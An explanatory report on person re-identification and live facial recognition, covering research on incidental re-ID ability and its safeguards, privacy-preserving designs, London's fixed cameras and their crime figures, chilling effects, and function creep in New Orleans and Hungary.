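Suppose a re-ID system gives the woman the number 4071 when she leaves the station. The table shows what the system might record over the next few hours.

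| Time | Camera | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 08:04 | Railway station | Person 4071 |
| 08:31 | Council office | Person 4071 |
| 12:47 | Supermarket, till 3 | Person 4071 |
| 13:10 | Entrance to a block of flats | Person 4071 |

None of these records contains her name. But the supermarket also recorded a card payment at till 3 at 12:47, and the payment or a loyalty account can lead to a name. Anyone who holds both sets of records can put that name on all four rows, including the two from before she entered the shop. A face match at the council office would also link a name to all four rows.

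An operator that stores the embeddings can build a person's route weeks later, even if it didn't suspect them at the time. At four bytes per number, each sighting takes up only about eight kilobytes. Banning names from the re-ID database gives little protection if another database can supply the names.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If the figure at the block of flats was another woman in a green coat, joining the records links the first woman's name to the second woman's home. Because the payment record is accurate, the whole route may look more reliable than it is.

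### Search software that learned to recognise people by accident

Software can learn to re-identify people even if nobody designed it to. Nguyen and colleagues studied instance search, which finds every appearance of a particular object in a collection of images or video. Police might use it to look for a specific car or bag. The software cuts each object out of its background, turns it into an embedding and stores that in an index. To protect privacy, a police force could choose a model trained only on animals, vehicles and other objects.

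The researchers tested whether that would help. They made two training sets of about 93,000 images each from YouTube-VIS, a collection of labelled videos. One included 1,792 people among its 3,308 objects, and the other had no people. They trained several networks on each set and used them to search for people. The table shows the mAP for CLIP, a widely used image network.

| Test collection | People in training set | No people in training set |
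|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| OVIS, with many partly hidden figures | 68.4% | 66.9% |
| CUHK03, surveillance pictures | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| Market-1501, surveillance pictures | 26.3% | 23.5% |

Removing people from the training set made almost no difference, and the same was true for the other three networks. A network has to use colour, texture and shape to tell one car or dog from another, and these features also distinguish people.

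The researchers also trained the network from scratch, without any people in the training data, and it still scored 78.4 per cent on YouTube-VIS and 19.6 per cent on CUHK03. This is the best evidence that the ability comes from learning to tell objects apart. The results with CLIP are weaker evidence because it had already learned from a huge collection of web images, which certainly included people, and it scored 68.3 per cent on YouTube-VIS even without further training.

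The high scores on YouTube-VIS overstate the practical risk, because the pictures of each person come from a single video, with the same clothes and often the same lighting. The researchers also gave the networks perfect outlines of each figure. The score of 33.8 per cent on CUHK03 is a better guide to surveillance. It is far below the 85.6 per cent that Zhang and colleagues' specialised system achieved, but well above the 11.8 per cent of Aufschläger and colleagues' network, which had learned from pictures of people taken in a different place. The last two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but software sold for finding objects can evidently find people passably well.

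Most of this ability does not depend on faces. When the researchers restricted both the query and the stored pictures to upper clothing, mAP on CUHK03 was still 25.6 per cent. With bags alone it was 18.5 per cent. Aufschläger and colleagues had a model describe each picture in short phrases such as "black backpack". A network given only these descriptions ranked the right person first in 31.8 per cent of searches on Market-1501. Blurring faces before releasing or sharing footage therefore leaves much of the information re-ID uses.

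Nguyen and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first, index exclusion, uses a detector to label each object and leaves anything labelled as a person out of the index. The second, confusion loss, penalises the network during training for giving similar embeddings to pictures of people, so that two pictures of the same person no longer end up close together. The table shows the results for YouTube-VIS.

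| Safeguard | mAP for people | mAP for other objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% |

Together the safeguards almost eliminate searches for people, but they reduce performance in searches for other objects by about eight percentage points, and by 12 points on OVIS. Index exclusion alone gives most of the protection and reduces performance by less than one point, but people whom the detector mislabels stay searchable. Neither safeguard is complete, because searches based on only part of a person's appearance still sometimes succeed.

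The safeguards also differ in how easily an operator could undo them. Index exclusion is a filter that someone with access to the software could switch off, but confusion loss changes the network itself, so an operator would have to retrain or replace it. A buyer who wants a lasting guarantee may find the extra seven-point drop acceptable.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing whether software can follow people between cameras before it goes on sale and again once it is in use. A supplier's statement that it trained the product without pictures of people is very weak evidence that the product cannot follow them.

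### Veritone's Track

American police use Track, a product from the video analysis company Veritone that is designed to find people without using their faces. It searches footage by body size, sex, hair, clothing and accessories, and arranges the sightings of a person on a timeline. O'Donnell (2025), in the MIT Technology Review article *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans*, reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. At the time, it worked only on recorded video. Veritone offers it through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the matching probably runs in data centres, not in the cameras.

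Parts of the United States restrict police use of face recognition, and Veritone presents Track as a way to help investigators where they aren't allowed to track faces or where a face is hidden. Its chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, also hopes that it will clear innocent people. This is plausible, since a timeline could show that a man in a jacket like the robber's was across town during the robbery.

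The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects that Track raises many of the same privacy concerns as face recognition. It also told O'Donnell that it had not seen a non-biometric tracking system used on this scale in the United States before.

Whether Track defeats the purpose of a face recognition ban depends on what the ban was for, and a law that names only face recognition doesn't make that clear. If lawmakers mainly wanted to stop police from arresting people over a mistaken face match, a tool that only narrows down footage for an investigator may be acceptable. But if they wanted to stop police from reconstructing where people have been, Track does what they were trying to prevent.

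### Whether body matching is biometric

European law raises a similar problem, because it protects biometric data more strongly than ordinary personal data. Re-ID almost certainly involves personal data. Nguyen and colleagues cite official guidance that treats video surveillance as a whole as processing data about identifiable people, even if the operator never identifies some of them. Basic requirements, such as collecting no more data than necessary, therefore apply to data about a person's clothing as well as their face.

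The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police, defines biometric data as data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person.

Nguyen and colleagues think re-ID probably fails this test because it mostly relies on clothes, bags and soft biometrics such as build and hair, which are neither unique to one person nor stable over time. They also warn that under a broader reading, any AI search for a person's image would count as biometric identification, and the distinction between biometric and ordinary personal data would lose its meaning.

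There is also a good case for the opposite view, and part of it comes from the same study. A re-ID system, like a face recognition system, makes a template from a photograph and compares it with other templates. Body shape is a physical characteristic, and gait is a behavioural one. It is hard to tell which features a network used for a particular match, so an operator would struggle to prove that the network relied only on the person's coat. A combination of common traits can also single out one person, even if thousands of people share each trait.

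According to Nguyen and colleagues, under guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sorting people in a video by age and sex does not trigger the special rules for sensitive data if it is done without templates that uniquely identify them. The guidance does not address whether combining many such traits would. This question matters more with newer systems, which can describe such traits in writing. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the software rejected a match between two people in similar clothes, and its written explanation described one as an Asian woman and the other as an Asian man.

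The answer may also change as the technology improves. A short-term system that matches coats could reasonably be said to fall outside the definition. A long-term system has to ignore the coat and rely on features that stay the same from day to day, such as body shape and movement. As it gets better at this, it becomes harder to argue that it uses nothing stable or distinctive.

The EU's AI Act defines its own terms, so a conclusion reached under data protection law does not necessarily apply to the Act's restrictions on police use of biometric identification. Nguyen and colleagues argue that re-ID could escape the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal, not the final law. Their broader concern doesn't depend on the exact wording, because rules that cover only biometric identification can miss software that follows people just as effectively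 by other means.

### Designs that protect privacy, and what they give up

Some engineers try to make re-ID less intrusive by recording less. In *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization*, Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2025) used depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in the scene instead of its colour. A depth camera on the ceiling records how people move and the shape of their heads and shoulders, but no recognisable faces.

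The researchers wanted to match people entering an area with the same people leaving it, for example to study how passengers use a station. In a test collection of 1,027 people, searches using only depth data ranked the right person first 88.4 per cent of the time. Adding colour raised this to 99.5 per cent.

Matching everyone at once raised accuracy with depth alone from 88.4 to 94.6 per cent. Suppose Anna and Ben enter a room and two figures leave it. Anna's embedding is 0.2 from the first figure's and 0.3 from the second's. Ben's is 0.25 from the first and 0.9 from the second. Both are closest to the first figure, but only one of them can be that person. The software chooses the pairs with the smallest total distance, so it matches Anna with the second figure and Ben with the first, for a total of 0.55 instead of 1.1.

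The system works only if everyone who enters also leaves, once, past the same cameras. A room with one door may meet that condition, but a town centre does not. The system also did much worse in unfamiliar settings. Without retraining, and using only depth data, it ranked the right person first in 47.8 per cent of searches in a second overhead collection, and in 25 per cent when the camera faced people from the front.

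An operator who uses depth cameras loses images that could identify a thief or serve as evidence in court, but employees can't browse the footage for faces, and a hacker who steals it gets no portraits. People are still traceable, because the system is designed to recognise them again. If a depth camera hangs above till 3, the operator can use the card payment at 12:47 to put a name to the figure as easily as with a colour camera. Because the system relies on body shape and movement, it might also meet the legal definition of biometric data more easily than one that matches clothing.

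Others alter the footage after recording it. *Emergent AI Surveillance* cites earlier research in which hiding faces gave minimal protection against re-ID, so the rest of the person's appearance has to change too. *StablePrivacy* (2026) does this with an image generator and tests the result with re-ID software. Aufschläger and colleagues suggest using software that finds the most revealing details, such as an unusual bag, and masks only those. Both approaches suit footage that an organisation wants to publish or use for research. They are of little use to an operator who wants to find a particular person later, because they remove the details needed for the search.

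Private descriptors are meant to keep the search working. The system by Fu and colleagues adds random noise to each embedding before storing it, which should make it hard for someone who steals the database to learn much about any one person. Each search can reveal a little more, so the system also tracks the total revealed and blocks further searches once it reaches a limit. Police might find that hard to accept in the middle of an investigation.

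A search works only if two embeddings of the same person stay close together, but noise moves them apart. Fu and colleagues report that their system still ranked the right person first in 90.5 per cent of searches on Market-1501, down from 97.5 per cent without noise. This is hard to believe, because at that privacy setting their own formula requires noise that would typically change a similarity score by nearly five times the highest possible score, making the ranking close to random. Either the system added much less noise than the formula requires, and the privacy guarantee doesn't hold, or the accuracy figure is wrong.

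Even a working version would mainly protect people from thieves and curious outsiders. The operator could still search for the woman in the green coat, because the descriptors are designed for such searches.

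## What continuous monitoring reveals and how people respond

A fixed camera on someone's way to work can scan her face every day, whereas a police van that scans a shopping street for an afternoon scans most passers-by only once. If the camera's operator keeps the results, they add up to a record of her habits. The operator can start this record without her name and add it later from a single face match or a link made by person re-identification.

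### From one scan to hundreds

How often a camera is switched on matters more than whether it is on a van or a lamppost. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests over 24 operations with fixed cameras in Croydon. At one arrest every 35 minutes, that works out to about 101 hours, or roughly four hours per operation, so the cameras were on for a little over 2 per cent of the six months.

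Suppose a woman walks past the same spot twice a day for six months, or 125 working days. The table shows how many times she would be scanned if each short operation caught one of her two walks that day.

| How the police use the cameras | Scans in six months |
|---|---|
| Van, once a month | 6 |
| One fixed camera, 24 operations as in Croydon | 24 |
| One fixed camera, on all day | 250 |
| Twelve fixed cameras, on all day | 3,000 |

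Moving from a van deployed once a month to Croydon's pattern of use quadruples the number of scans, and leaving the same camera on all day increases it another tenfold.

### What repeated sightings reveal

A few sightings are usually enough to distinguish one person's movements from everyone else's. The best-known evidence comes from phones, not cameras. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of records showing the hour and nearest antenna for each call or message by 1.5 million mobile phone users. Four of these points in time and place, picked at random, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the users.

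A simple calculation shows why so few are needed. If a record covers N people, and a fraction r of them appear at any given place and hour, the number who match k separate sightings by chance is about:

N × r^k

Suppose a town has 100,000 people and each camera sees 500 of them, or 0.5%, in an hour. If people moved at random, about 500 would match one sighting, two or three would match two, and probably nobody would match three by chance. But colleagues and neighbours walk the same routes at the same times, so it may take more sightings to tell them apart.

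A phone leaves records almost everywhere its owner goes, while a camera covers only one stretch of pavement. But a camera records the place to within a few metres and the time to the second, far more precisely than the phone records did. To identify someone whose movements single her out, an observer has to know a few of those movements from another source, as a colleague, a former partner or an employer easily might.

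Repeated sightings also reveal why someone goes to a place. Suppose a camera stands outside a mosque, and 10 per cent of the people it records attend Friday prayers there. Each attender passes the camera at prayer time on 80 per cent of Fridays, and everyone else does so on 10 per cent. The table shows the chance that a person seen at prayer time on several Fridays in a row attends the prayers.

| Fridays seen in a row | Chance that she attends |
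|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 98% |

Three Friday sightings of a woman near a place of worship may appear to settle her religion, where one would leave it uncertain. But this inference treats each sighting as independent evidence, which is wrong if she works next door and passes every Friday at lunchtime. A longer record would show the difference, because a worker would also pass on Tuesdays. The same method could suggest that someone is having regular treatment at a hospital clinic, although an analyst could mistake the clinic's cleaner for a patient. It could also suggest that someone belongs to a trade union that meets on the first Monday of the month.

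The times at which people pass a camera can reveal friendships. If two strangers pass in the same hour, the chance that they pass within five seconds of each other is about 1 in 360. The chance of that happening on two separate occasions is about 1 in 130,000. Two people who repeatedly pass within five seconds of each other are therefore probably walking together, unless something else, such as a train timetable, brings them there at the same time.

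Political activity can be even easier to detect, because a march has a known route and time. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news, lists a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. The same search would work just as well on peaceful marchers who passed those cameras.

Deleting non-matching face templates immediately prevents nearly all of this, because it leaves no series of sightings to analyse, however often the camera scans someone. But if the operator also records ordinary video, someone can run face recognition on it later and compile the sightings. A privacy assessment of a fixed camera therefore has to cover how long the operator keeps video as well as what happens to templates.

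Deletion also does not protect people on the watchlist. The Home Office reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification requirements. At an annual carnival, such stops are a limited intrusion on people whom the courts have placed under supervision. But a man on the register who lives beside a permanent camera could trigger an alert every time he goes out, and the saved alerts would form a record of his movements, which deletion prevents for everyone else.

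But such checks can prevent serious harm. In January 2025, officers with a van in Denmark Hill, south London, stopped a 73-year-old registered sex offender after an alert and found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. He later went to prison for two years.

### London's fixed cameras

The Croydon pilot was the Metropolitan Police's first use of fixed cameras for live face recognition. The police put the cameras at the north and south ends of the high street. More than 470,000 people walked past, although this is presumably the number of passes, so a shopper who walked the length of the street and back may have been counted several times. The cameras gave one false alert, which led to a brief stop.

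Those arrested included a man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years over a 2004 assault. The force also reports 37 arrests for breaching court-imposed conditions. It has kept using the cameras since the pilot ended.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and a faster rollout across London from 2027. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reports that dozens of these cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. Big Brother Watch's *The Guardian* (2026), a note on that newspaper's coverage, reports that six more areas are planned for the coming year.

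Oxford Street is due to get its cameras in December. About 500,000 people use the street each day, according to ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian report based on Britain's PA news agency. If the cameras scanned all of them, one day would produce more scans than the six months in Croydon. Two days would produce roughly as many as police made in Westminster in all of 2025, which Campbell-Lange's *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’* puts at just over a million.

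It is unclear whether any of the Oxford Street cameras were scanning by 5 December 2026, or where their matching will run.

The Met plans to move the new West End cameras as crime patterns change and doesn't call them permanent, although press reports do. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* describes them as active only during deployments, with officers present. If the Met keeps to that, it will use the cameras roughly as it does in Croydon, but in much bigger crowds.

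Limited police staffing is a reason to expect limited hours, at least at first. At Croydon's rate of one arrest for every 2,700 passes, scanning everyone on Oxford Street would lead to more than 180 arrests a day, far more than officers could handle. The true rate would probably be lower and would fall as police caught the people on the list, but officers would still have to respond to each alert. Staffing would no longer limit the hours if police used the cameras to record where listed people go instead of stopping them.

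The government's planned law may not restrict the hours much either. The Home Office wants to allow live face recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area. On a street with half a million visitors a day, some wanted people will almost always be present.

### Did the Croydon cameras reduce crime?

The Metropolitan Police report that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent during the pilot compared with the same period a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. The Home Office repeated both figures in November when arguing for the technology. Comparing the same months of two years removes seasonal effects such as Christmas shopping, but it cannot show what would have happened without the cameras.

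For that, the force would need a comparison area, a similar town centre without the cameras. The usual estimate is:

effect = change in Croydon − change in the comparison area

If crime in similar centres fell by 6 per cent over the same period, the cameras could account for at most 4.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. If crime rose elsewhere, the cameras may have reduced it by more than the headline figure. In its announcement, the force didn't provide a comparison area, define "the area" or give the number of offences.

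The missing counts matter most for the 21 per cent fall. The number of offences varies from year to year even if nothing changes. If offences occur independently of one another, a 21 per cent fall could easily be chance unless the first period had more than about 155 offences. For a 10.5 per cent fall, the threshold is about 660. A busy town centre probably has more than 660 recorded crimes in six months, but it might not have 155 offences in the narrower category.

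The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so recorded crime there might have fallen without the trial. If ten districts each average 1,000 offences in six months, with random variation of about 8 per cent, the worst will typically record about 1,120. If the police pick that district for a trial, its figure will tend to fall back towards 1,000 the next year, a drop of 11 per cent, even if the trial does nothing. Croydon had been known for high crime for more than one year, so this effect was probably smaller there.

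Besides the cameras, each operation had neighbourhood officers and face recognition specialists on the street throughout, and visible officers may deter crime even without camera alerts. In the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, the borough's mayor, Jason Perry, describes the pilot as part of a "zero-tolerance approach". If that approach brought other measures to the town centre, the same figures would include their effects.

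Some of the crime may have moved. A shoplifter who hears about cameras on the high street can go to a retail park or take a train to the next town. If offences fell by 105 on the high street and rose by 60 nearby, the net reduction would be 45. Analysts would have to check offences in the surrounding streets and in other centres that are easy to reach from Croydon, but the police announcement includes no such check.

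The cameras may still have had an effect. The force links 61 per cent of the offences behind the arrests to Croydon, and removing even a few dozen prolific local offenders could prevent a good deal of crime. The arrests are much stronger evidence than the crime figures because each one started with an alert. Officers would eventually have caught some of those people without the cameras, though perhaps not the woman who had avoided arrest for two decades.

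The West End rollout would allow a better test. If the police listed 12 suitable areas and randomly chose six to get cameras first, the other six would be a fair comparison group. Because the cameras are movable, the police could also randomly choose when to use each location. They would need to publish offence counts, boundaries and operating hours, and record how many officers were present, so that analysts could separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patrols.

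### Whether people change their behaviour

Civil-liberties groups argue that cameras can restrict freedom even if they never make a mistake, because people who think the authorities may identify them will avoid lawful activities that could look bad later, such as attending a protest or visiting an immigration adviser. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It depends on what people believe about the cameras, so deleting every non-match may not prevent it if people don't know about the deletion or don't trust the police to carry it out.

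Fixed cameras probably make such doubts more common. A police van is conspicuous, and Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (May 2026) showed temporary signs warning pedestrians of an operation. A camera on a lamppost looks the same whether it is scanning or not. A permanent sign under it would not help much, because people still could not tell whether the system was on that day.

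The police case for deterrence relies on the same uncertainty. The Croydon cameras were on for only about 2 per cent of the time, so if they discouraged crime beyond those 101 hours, it was partly because offenders didn't know when the cameras were on. People thinking of joining a demonstration don't know either, so anyone who accepts that this uncertainty deters crime has reason to accept that it may also deter protest.

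Jaffer reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about face recognition, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance. A poll like this measures worry, not whether people change their behaviour. People who say they would avoid a street with cameras may still go there to shop, and others may change their habits without admitting it or noticing.

The evidence that monitoring changes behaviour is better online. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared readership of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Readership had been rising, but it dropped after the leaks and then kept falling. Reading those articles was lawful, so this looks like a chilling effect, although a change in the news could also have reduced interest in the subject.

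The finding applies only partly to a shopping street. Someone can stop reading about terrorism and lose little, but a person who works on Oxford Street has to go there. People are more likely to stay away from gatherings that are optional and sensitive, such as a vigil or a support group. The people most affected may also be those with the most to fear from the authorities, who are the least likely to answer surveys about the police.

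Counting pedestrians would probably miss the people who stay away because of the cameras. Suppose a street averages 20,000 passers-by during an operation, and the number varies by about 10 per cent from day to day. Comparing 12 days with the cameras on and 12 with them off could not reliably detect a change of less than about 8 per cent. If 2 per cent of people stayed away, the cameras would appear to have no effect, even if those people included nearly everyone with an insecure immigration status.

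A useful study would measure particular activities instead of whole crowds. Researchers could compare attendance at advice centres, places of worship and small demonstrations before and after cameras arrive nearby, with similar places elsewhere as a control. They could also ask organisers whether regular attendees had stopped coming, and interview some of those who had. The rollout to further areas makes such a study possible, but only if researchers collect attendance figures before the cameras go up.

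People sometimes have reason to fear being noticed for their politics. Crow's Nest also lists a report that a fusion centre (an office where American agencies share intelligence) in Orange County told police to monitor people opposing Flock's cameras. The case shows that lawful opposition to surveillance has attracted police attention, but not that British police would do the same or that face recognition played any part.

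Critics also object to face recognition whether or not it changes people's behaviour. Big Brother Watch (2026) argues that the police cannot take the fingerprints of people they don't suspect of anything, and that taking a "faceprint" is no less intrusive. The comparison is sound in that the cameras scan everyone who passes, without suspicion or consent. It is weaker if the police delete the template, because they then have nothing to search later.

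### What the public accepts

In June, the head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, said that around 80 per cent of Londoners support the use of face recognition. This is consistent with the polling Jaffer reported, in which more than half had concerns about it. If both figures are right, at least 30 per cent support the technology and also have concerns. Different polls ask different questions, so this estimate is rough, but a large group evidently wants the police to have face recognition and worries about how they use it.

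The government has studied public attitudes more systematically. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) draws on a survey and a public consultation. The survey of 3,920 adults, chosen to be representative of England and Wales, covered their awareness of the technology, how acceptable they found its different uses, and their concerns. From the consultation, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, the government concluded that people strongly support the technology and its effectiveness in catching offenders, but that stronger safeguards are needed on how widely police use it.

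The survey is the better guide to national opinion, because people who answer a consultation choose to take part and usually have strong views. A simple random sample of 3,920 people would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points for national figures. For a minority that makes up 4 per cent of the population, the sample would include about 157 people, and the margin of error would be roughly eight points. The Home Office separately commissioned discussions with under-represented groups, which can explain why participants hold their views but cannot measure how common each view is.

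National support also doesn't show that the people who pass a camera every day consent to it. Someone in a village may approve of using face recognition to catch rapists but never be scanned, while a resident of central Croydon may want rapists caught just as strongly and still object to a camera at the end of her street. A survey of people who live and work near the fixed cameras, repeated after a year, would give a better idea of whether they get used to being scanned or come to resent it.

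The safeguards in Croydon answer several of the objections, especially the limited hours and the temporary watchlists, which the police drew up no more than 24 hours before each operation. The High Court upheld the force's policy in April, but the challengers plan to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

These safeguards are promises about how the police will use the cameras, which could do far more. For that reason, the human-rights group Liberty wants legislation before any expansion. Its director, Akiko Hart, told Foot that the police should pause their use of the technology until a law is in place. During a pause, the police would miss some dangerous people the cameras would have found. The case for waiting is stronger for new fixed cameras than for the existing vans, because a force that has bought dozens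 of cameras will find it harder to give them up if the law turns out to be strict.

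## How cameras come to be used for new purposes

Function creep on an existing camera network happens in four ways. The operator can switch on a function that the cameras already have, add new kinds of people to the watchlist, or give another organisation access. Lawmakers can also legalise a previously forbidden use.

### Switching on face recognition

North Tyneside Council announced its new cameras in March 2026 and told the press that they would help with investigations into "anti-social behaviour and other offences". In August, Liberty Investigates revealed that North Tyneside and Preston each had face recognition enabled on more than 100 cameras and that neither had consulted the public.

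Helen Bell, a Green councillor in North Tyneside, thought residents might be surprised that the cameras were in their town centres. She added that the council had talked about cost and safety without being clear about exactly what the cameras were.

Outsiders can struggle to find out whether a council uses face recognition. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire councils told the website Comparitech that they did, but later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. They may have misunderstood the first question or changed their settings in between, and nobody could tell which by looking at the cameras.

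Some councils have announced their plans before starting, which gave residents at least some time to object. Harlow said in June 2026 that it would build a camera network with face recognition and hoped to launch it by the end of August. Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, announced a £3.2 million investment in surveillance in September 2025, including live face recognition at ten busy places. Almost a year later, those cameras were not yet operational.

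It is unclear whether Preston and North Tyneside bought their cameras for face recognition or enabled it later. Project NOLA, a non-profit in New Orleans, is a clearer example of face recognition being added to an existing network. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded it in 2009. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, an NPR report from December 2025, Project NOLA collects video from over 5,000 cameras on private property, whose owners volunteer to host them and pay an annual fee. Lagarde added live face recognition in 2022 to cope with the volume of video, and about 200 of the most advanced cameras now have it. Hosts who joined before 2022 therefore joined a network without live face recognition.

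It is unclear whether the matching runs in the cameras or on a central computer. In Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, Lagarde describes about 200 cameras as able to run the software, which suggests that it runs in the cameras. NPR's reporter watched the system at Project NOLA's offices, where monitors showed the cameras searching for faces and a computer voice announced each match. That would be consistent with either possibility.

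Where the face recognition software runs affects how easily the system could grow. If it runs in the cameras, Project NOLA would have to upgrade or replace the other 4,800 cameras to cover the whole network. If a central computer does the matching, more computing power might be enough, although some of the older cameras may not film faces clearly enough.

### Adding people to the watchlist

Police watchlists often start with people wanted for arrest and later add people the police only want to check. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police arrested about one in 12 of the registered sex offenders they stopped after an alert. In Western Australia's trial, police had more conversations with registered sex offenders than they made arrests.

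Such checks can protect children, but the Carnival figures don't show whether the cameras found breaches that ordinary supervision would have missed. The police could find out by comparing the arrest rate with the share of home visits in which officers find a breach.

Project NOLA's "hot lists" hold about 250 people, some of them wanted by federal, state or local agencies. Lagarde told NPR that he also tracks others on his own initiative because they appear to be involved in serious crime. One alert during the reporter's visit was for someone on the "Tier Two" list, which Lagarde said meant the person had recently been seen with a gun and was involved in gang activity. He records how often people sell drugs, which drugs they sell and who is armed, and passes this information to the police once he thinks he has enough.

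Here the watchlist comes before the police investigation. On busy days the system produces hundreds of hits, roughly one for each person listed. With such a short list, software as accurate as NEC's at its default setting would produce only about four false alerts per million faces. If Project NOLA's software is as accurate, which is unclear, most of the hits are repeated sightings of the same people. Each sighting adds to the record of where a person goes, and some of these people are not wanted by any law enforcement agency.

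The evidence Lagarde collects may well lead to the arrest of violent people whom an understaffed police force would miss. But someone he lists by mistake has no obvious way to find out. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* notes that because Project NOLA is private, many of the public-records and oversight rules for city systems do not cover its data.

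Councils can define their lists just as loosely. An internal document from North Tyneside lists tracking "suspicious persons and activity" and searching for vulnerable people among the cameras' purposes. Most people would accept a narrow category such as missing people with dementia, but "suspicious" could describe almost anyone. In *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025), Helen Kimber, a data scientist at the security company Genetec, says the company's video software does not let customers search for that word because the results would reveal only the algorithm's bias. If an official chooses who is suspicious, the list may reflect the official's bias instead. A broad category also makes the list longer, which raises every passer-by's risk of a false alert.

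### Giving others access: New Orleans

Fraser Sampson, a former UK surveillance camera commissioner and now a director of the retail face recognition company Facewatch, told Walker that surveillance by the police now depends on "what they choose to do with the images from everyone else's camera", and no longer on where they put their own. The New Orleans police gained live face recognition this way, without buying any.

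New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, although police had already been using it for years. In 2022, at the request of then-mayor LaToya Cantrell, the council replaced the ban with a city law that allowed limited searches after the event in serious investigations, but not live scanning of crowds or real-time alerts. That same year, Lagarde added live face recognition to Project NOLA's cameras.

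Officers then began to receive live alerts from the cameras. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that by May 2025 police had used the network to find wanted people for at least two years. Officers individually downloaded and signed up for an app that sent an alert to their phones for each possible match. The city had no contract with Project NOLA, so the council had no agreement to debate or vote on.

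Anne Kirkpatrick, the head of the city's police, paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might break the 2022 ordinance. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that they did break it. Lagarde says he had been open about face recognition from the start, but the Post's article in May still surprised many people. Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts and what arrests had followed, figures the police department evidently did not have to hand.

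The pause covered only one agency, and Louisiana State Police and federal agencies continued to receive alerts. That same May, ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. According to Project NOLA, the state police sent it the escapees' details at 10:35 a.m., and its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter in less than ten minutes, which led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick called it "the exact reason" face recognition was critical.

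Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, proposed an ordinance that would have allowed police to use live face recognition from outside organisations, with rules and reporting requirements. In *Project Dystopia*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) argued that the council should not respond to a breach of the law by legalising it. The council postponed the discussion several times, and Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. A spokesperson for his mayoral campaign told Axios that the proposal's effects and a new state law on federal immigration enforcement needed further study.

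In September, Project NOLA, the private operator, cut off the police department's remote access to live video after footage it had supplied to help solve a homicide reached a television production company and became material for entertainment. Biometric Update says that the police department released the footage, while Lagarde told Axios that somebody at City Hall had shared it with the makers of a reality series, *Homicide Squad*. After a meeting in November, Project NOLA restored the live video but not the face recognition alerts.

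By December, it made fairly little difference whether the police had automatic alerts. Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA kept track of whom the police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted a wanted person. A tip presumably arrives more slowly than an automatic alert, and a person has to look at it first. But the police still learn where a wanted person is from live face recognition, which the 2022 ordinance does not allow them to use.

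Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared the arrangement to a "shell game". He fears that police can avoid the legal limits on their own surveillance if private citizens carry it out for them. Kirkpatrick also seems uneasy about relying on a private network and would prefer the city to run its own. According to Whittington, that idea has stalled because people fear that federal or state agencies would take over the city's network, particularly for immigration enforcement.

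That fear had some basis. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*, describes a $300 million federal grant programme that pays cities for policing technology on conditions that include cooperating with deportations. New Orleans, which was short of money, considered applying but announced on 31 August 2026 that it would not. A city that accepts such a grant to buy cameras for catching robbers may also have to help find migrants.

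It is unclear whether Project NOLA's face recognition has ever helped immigration officers. Lagarde says Project NOLA concentrates on felonies, but it sends matches to federal agencies and may have little control over how they use them. It is also unclear whether the New Orleans police were receiving live alerts again by late 2026.

### A new legal purpose: Hungary

Hungary made it possible for the police to use face recognition against people who attended a Pride march. Viktor Orbán's government did this through a series of laws, each of which relied on an earlier one:

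1. A "child protection" law of 2021 banned making content that portrayed homosexuality or gender transition available to under-18s.
2. In March 2025 parliament changed the law on assemblies, so that police could ban gatherings where such content appeared.
3. It also changed the rules on petty offences, so that police could fine people who attended a banned march.
4. It changed the law on facial image analysis, so that police could use automated face recognition for any petty offence.

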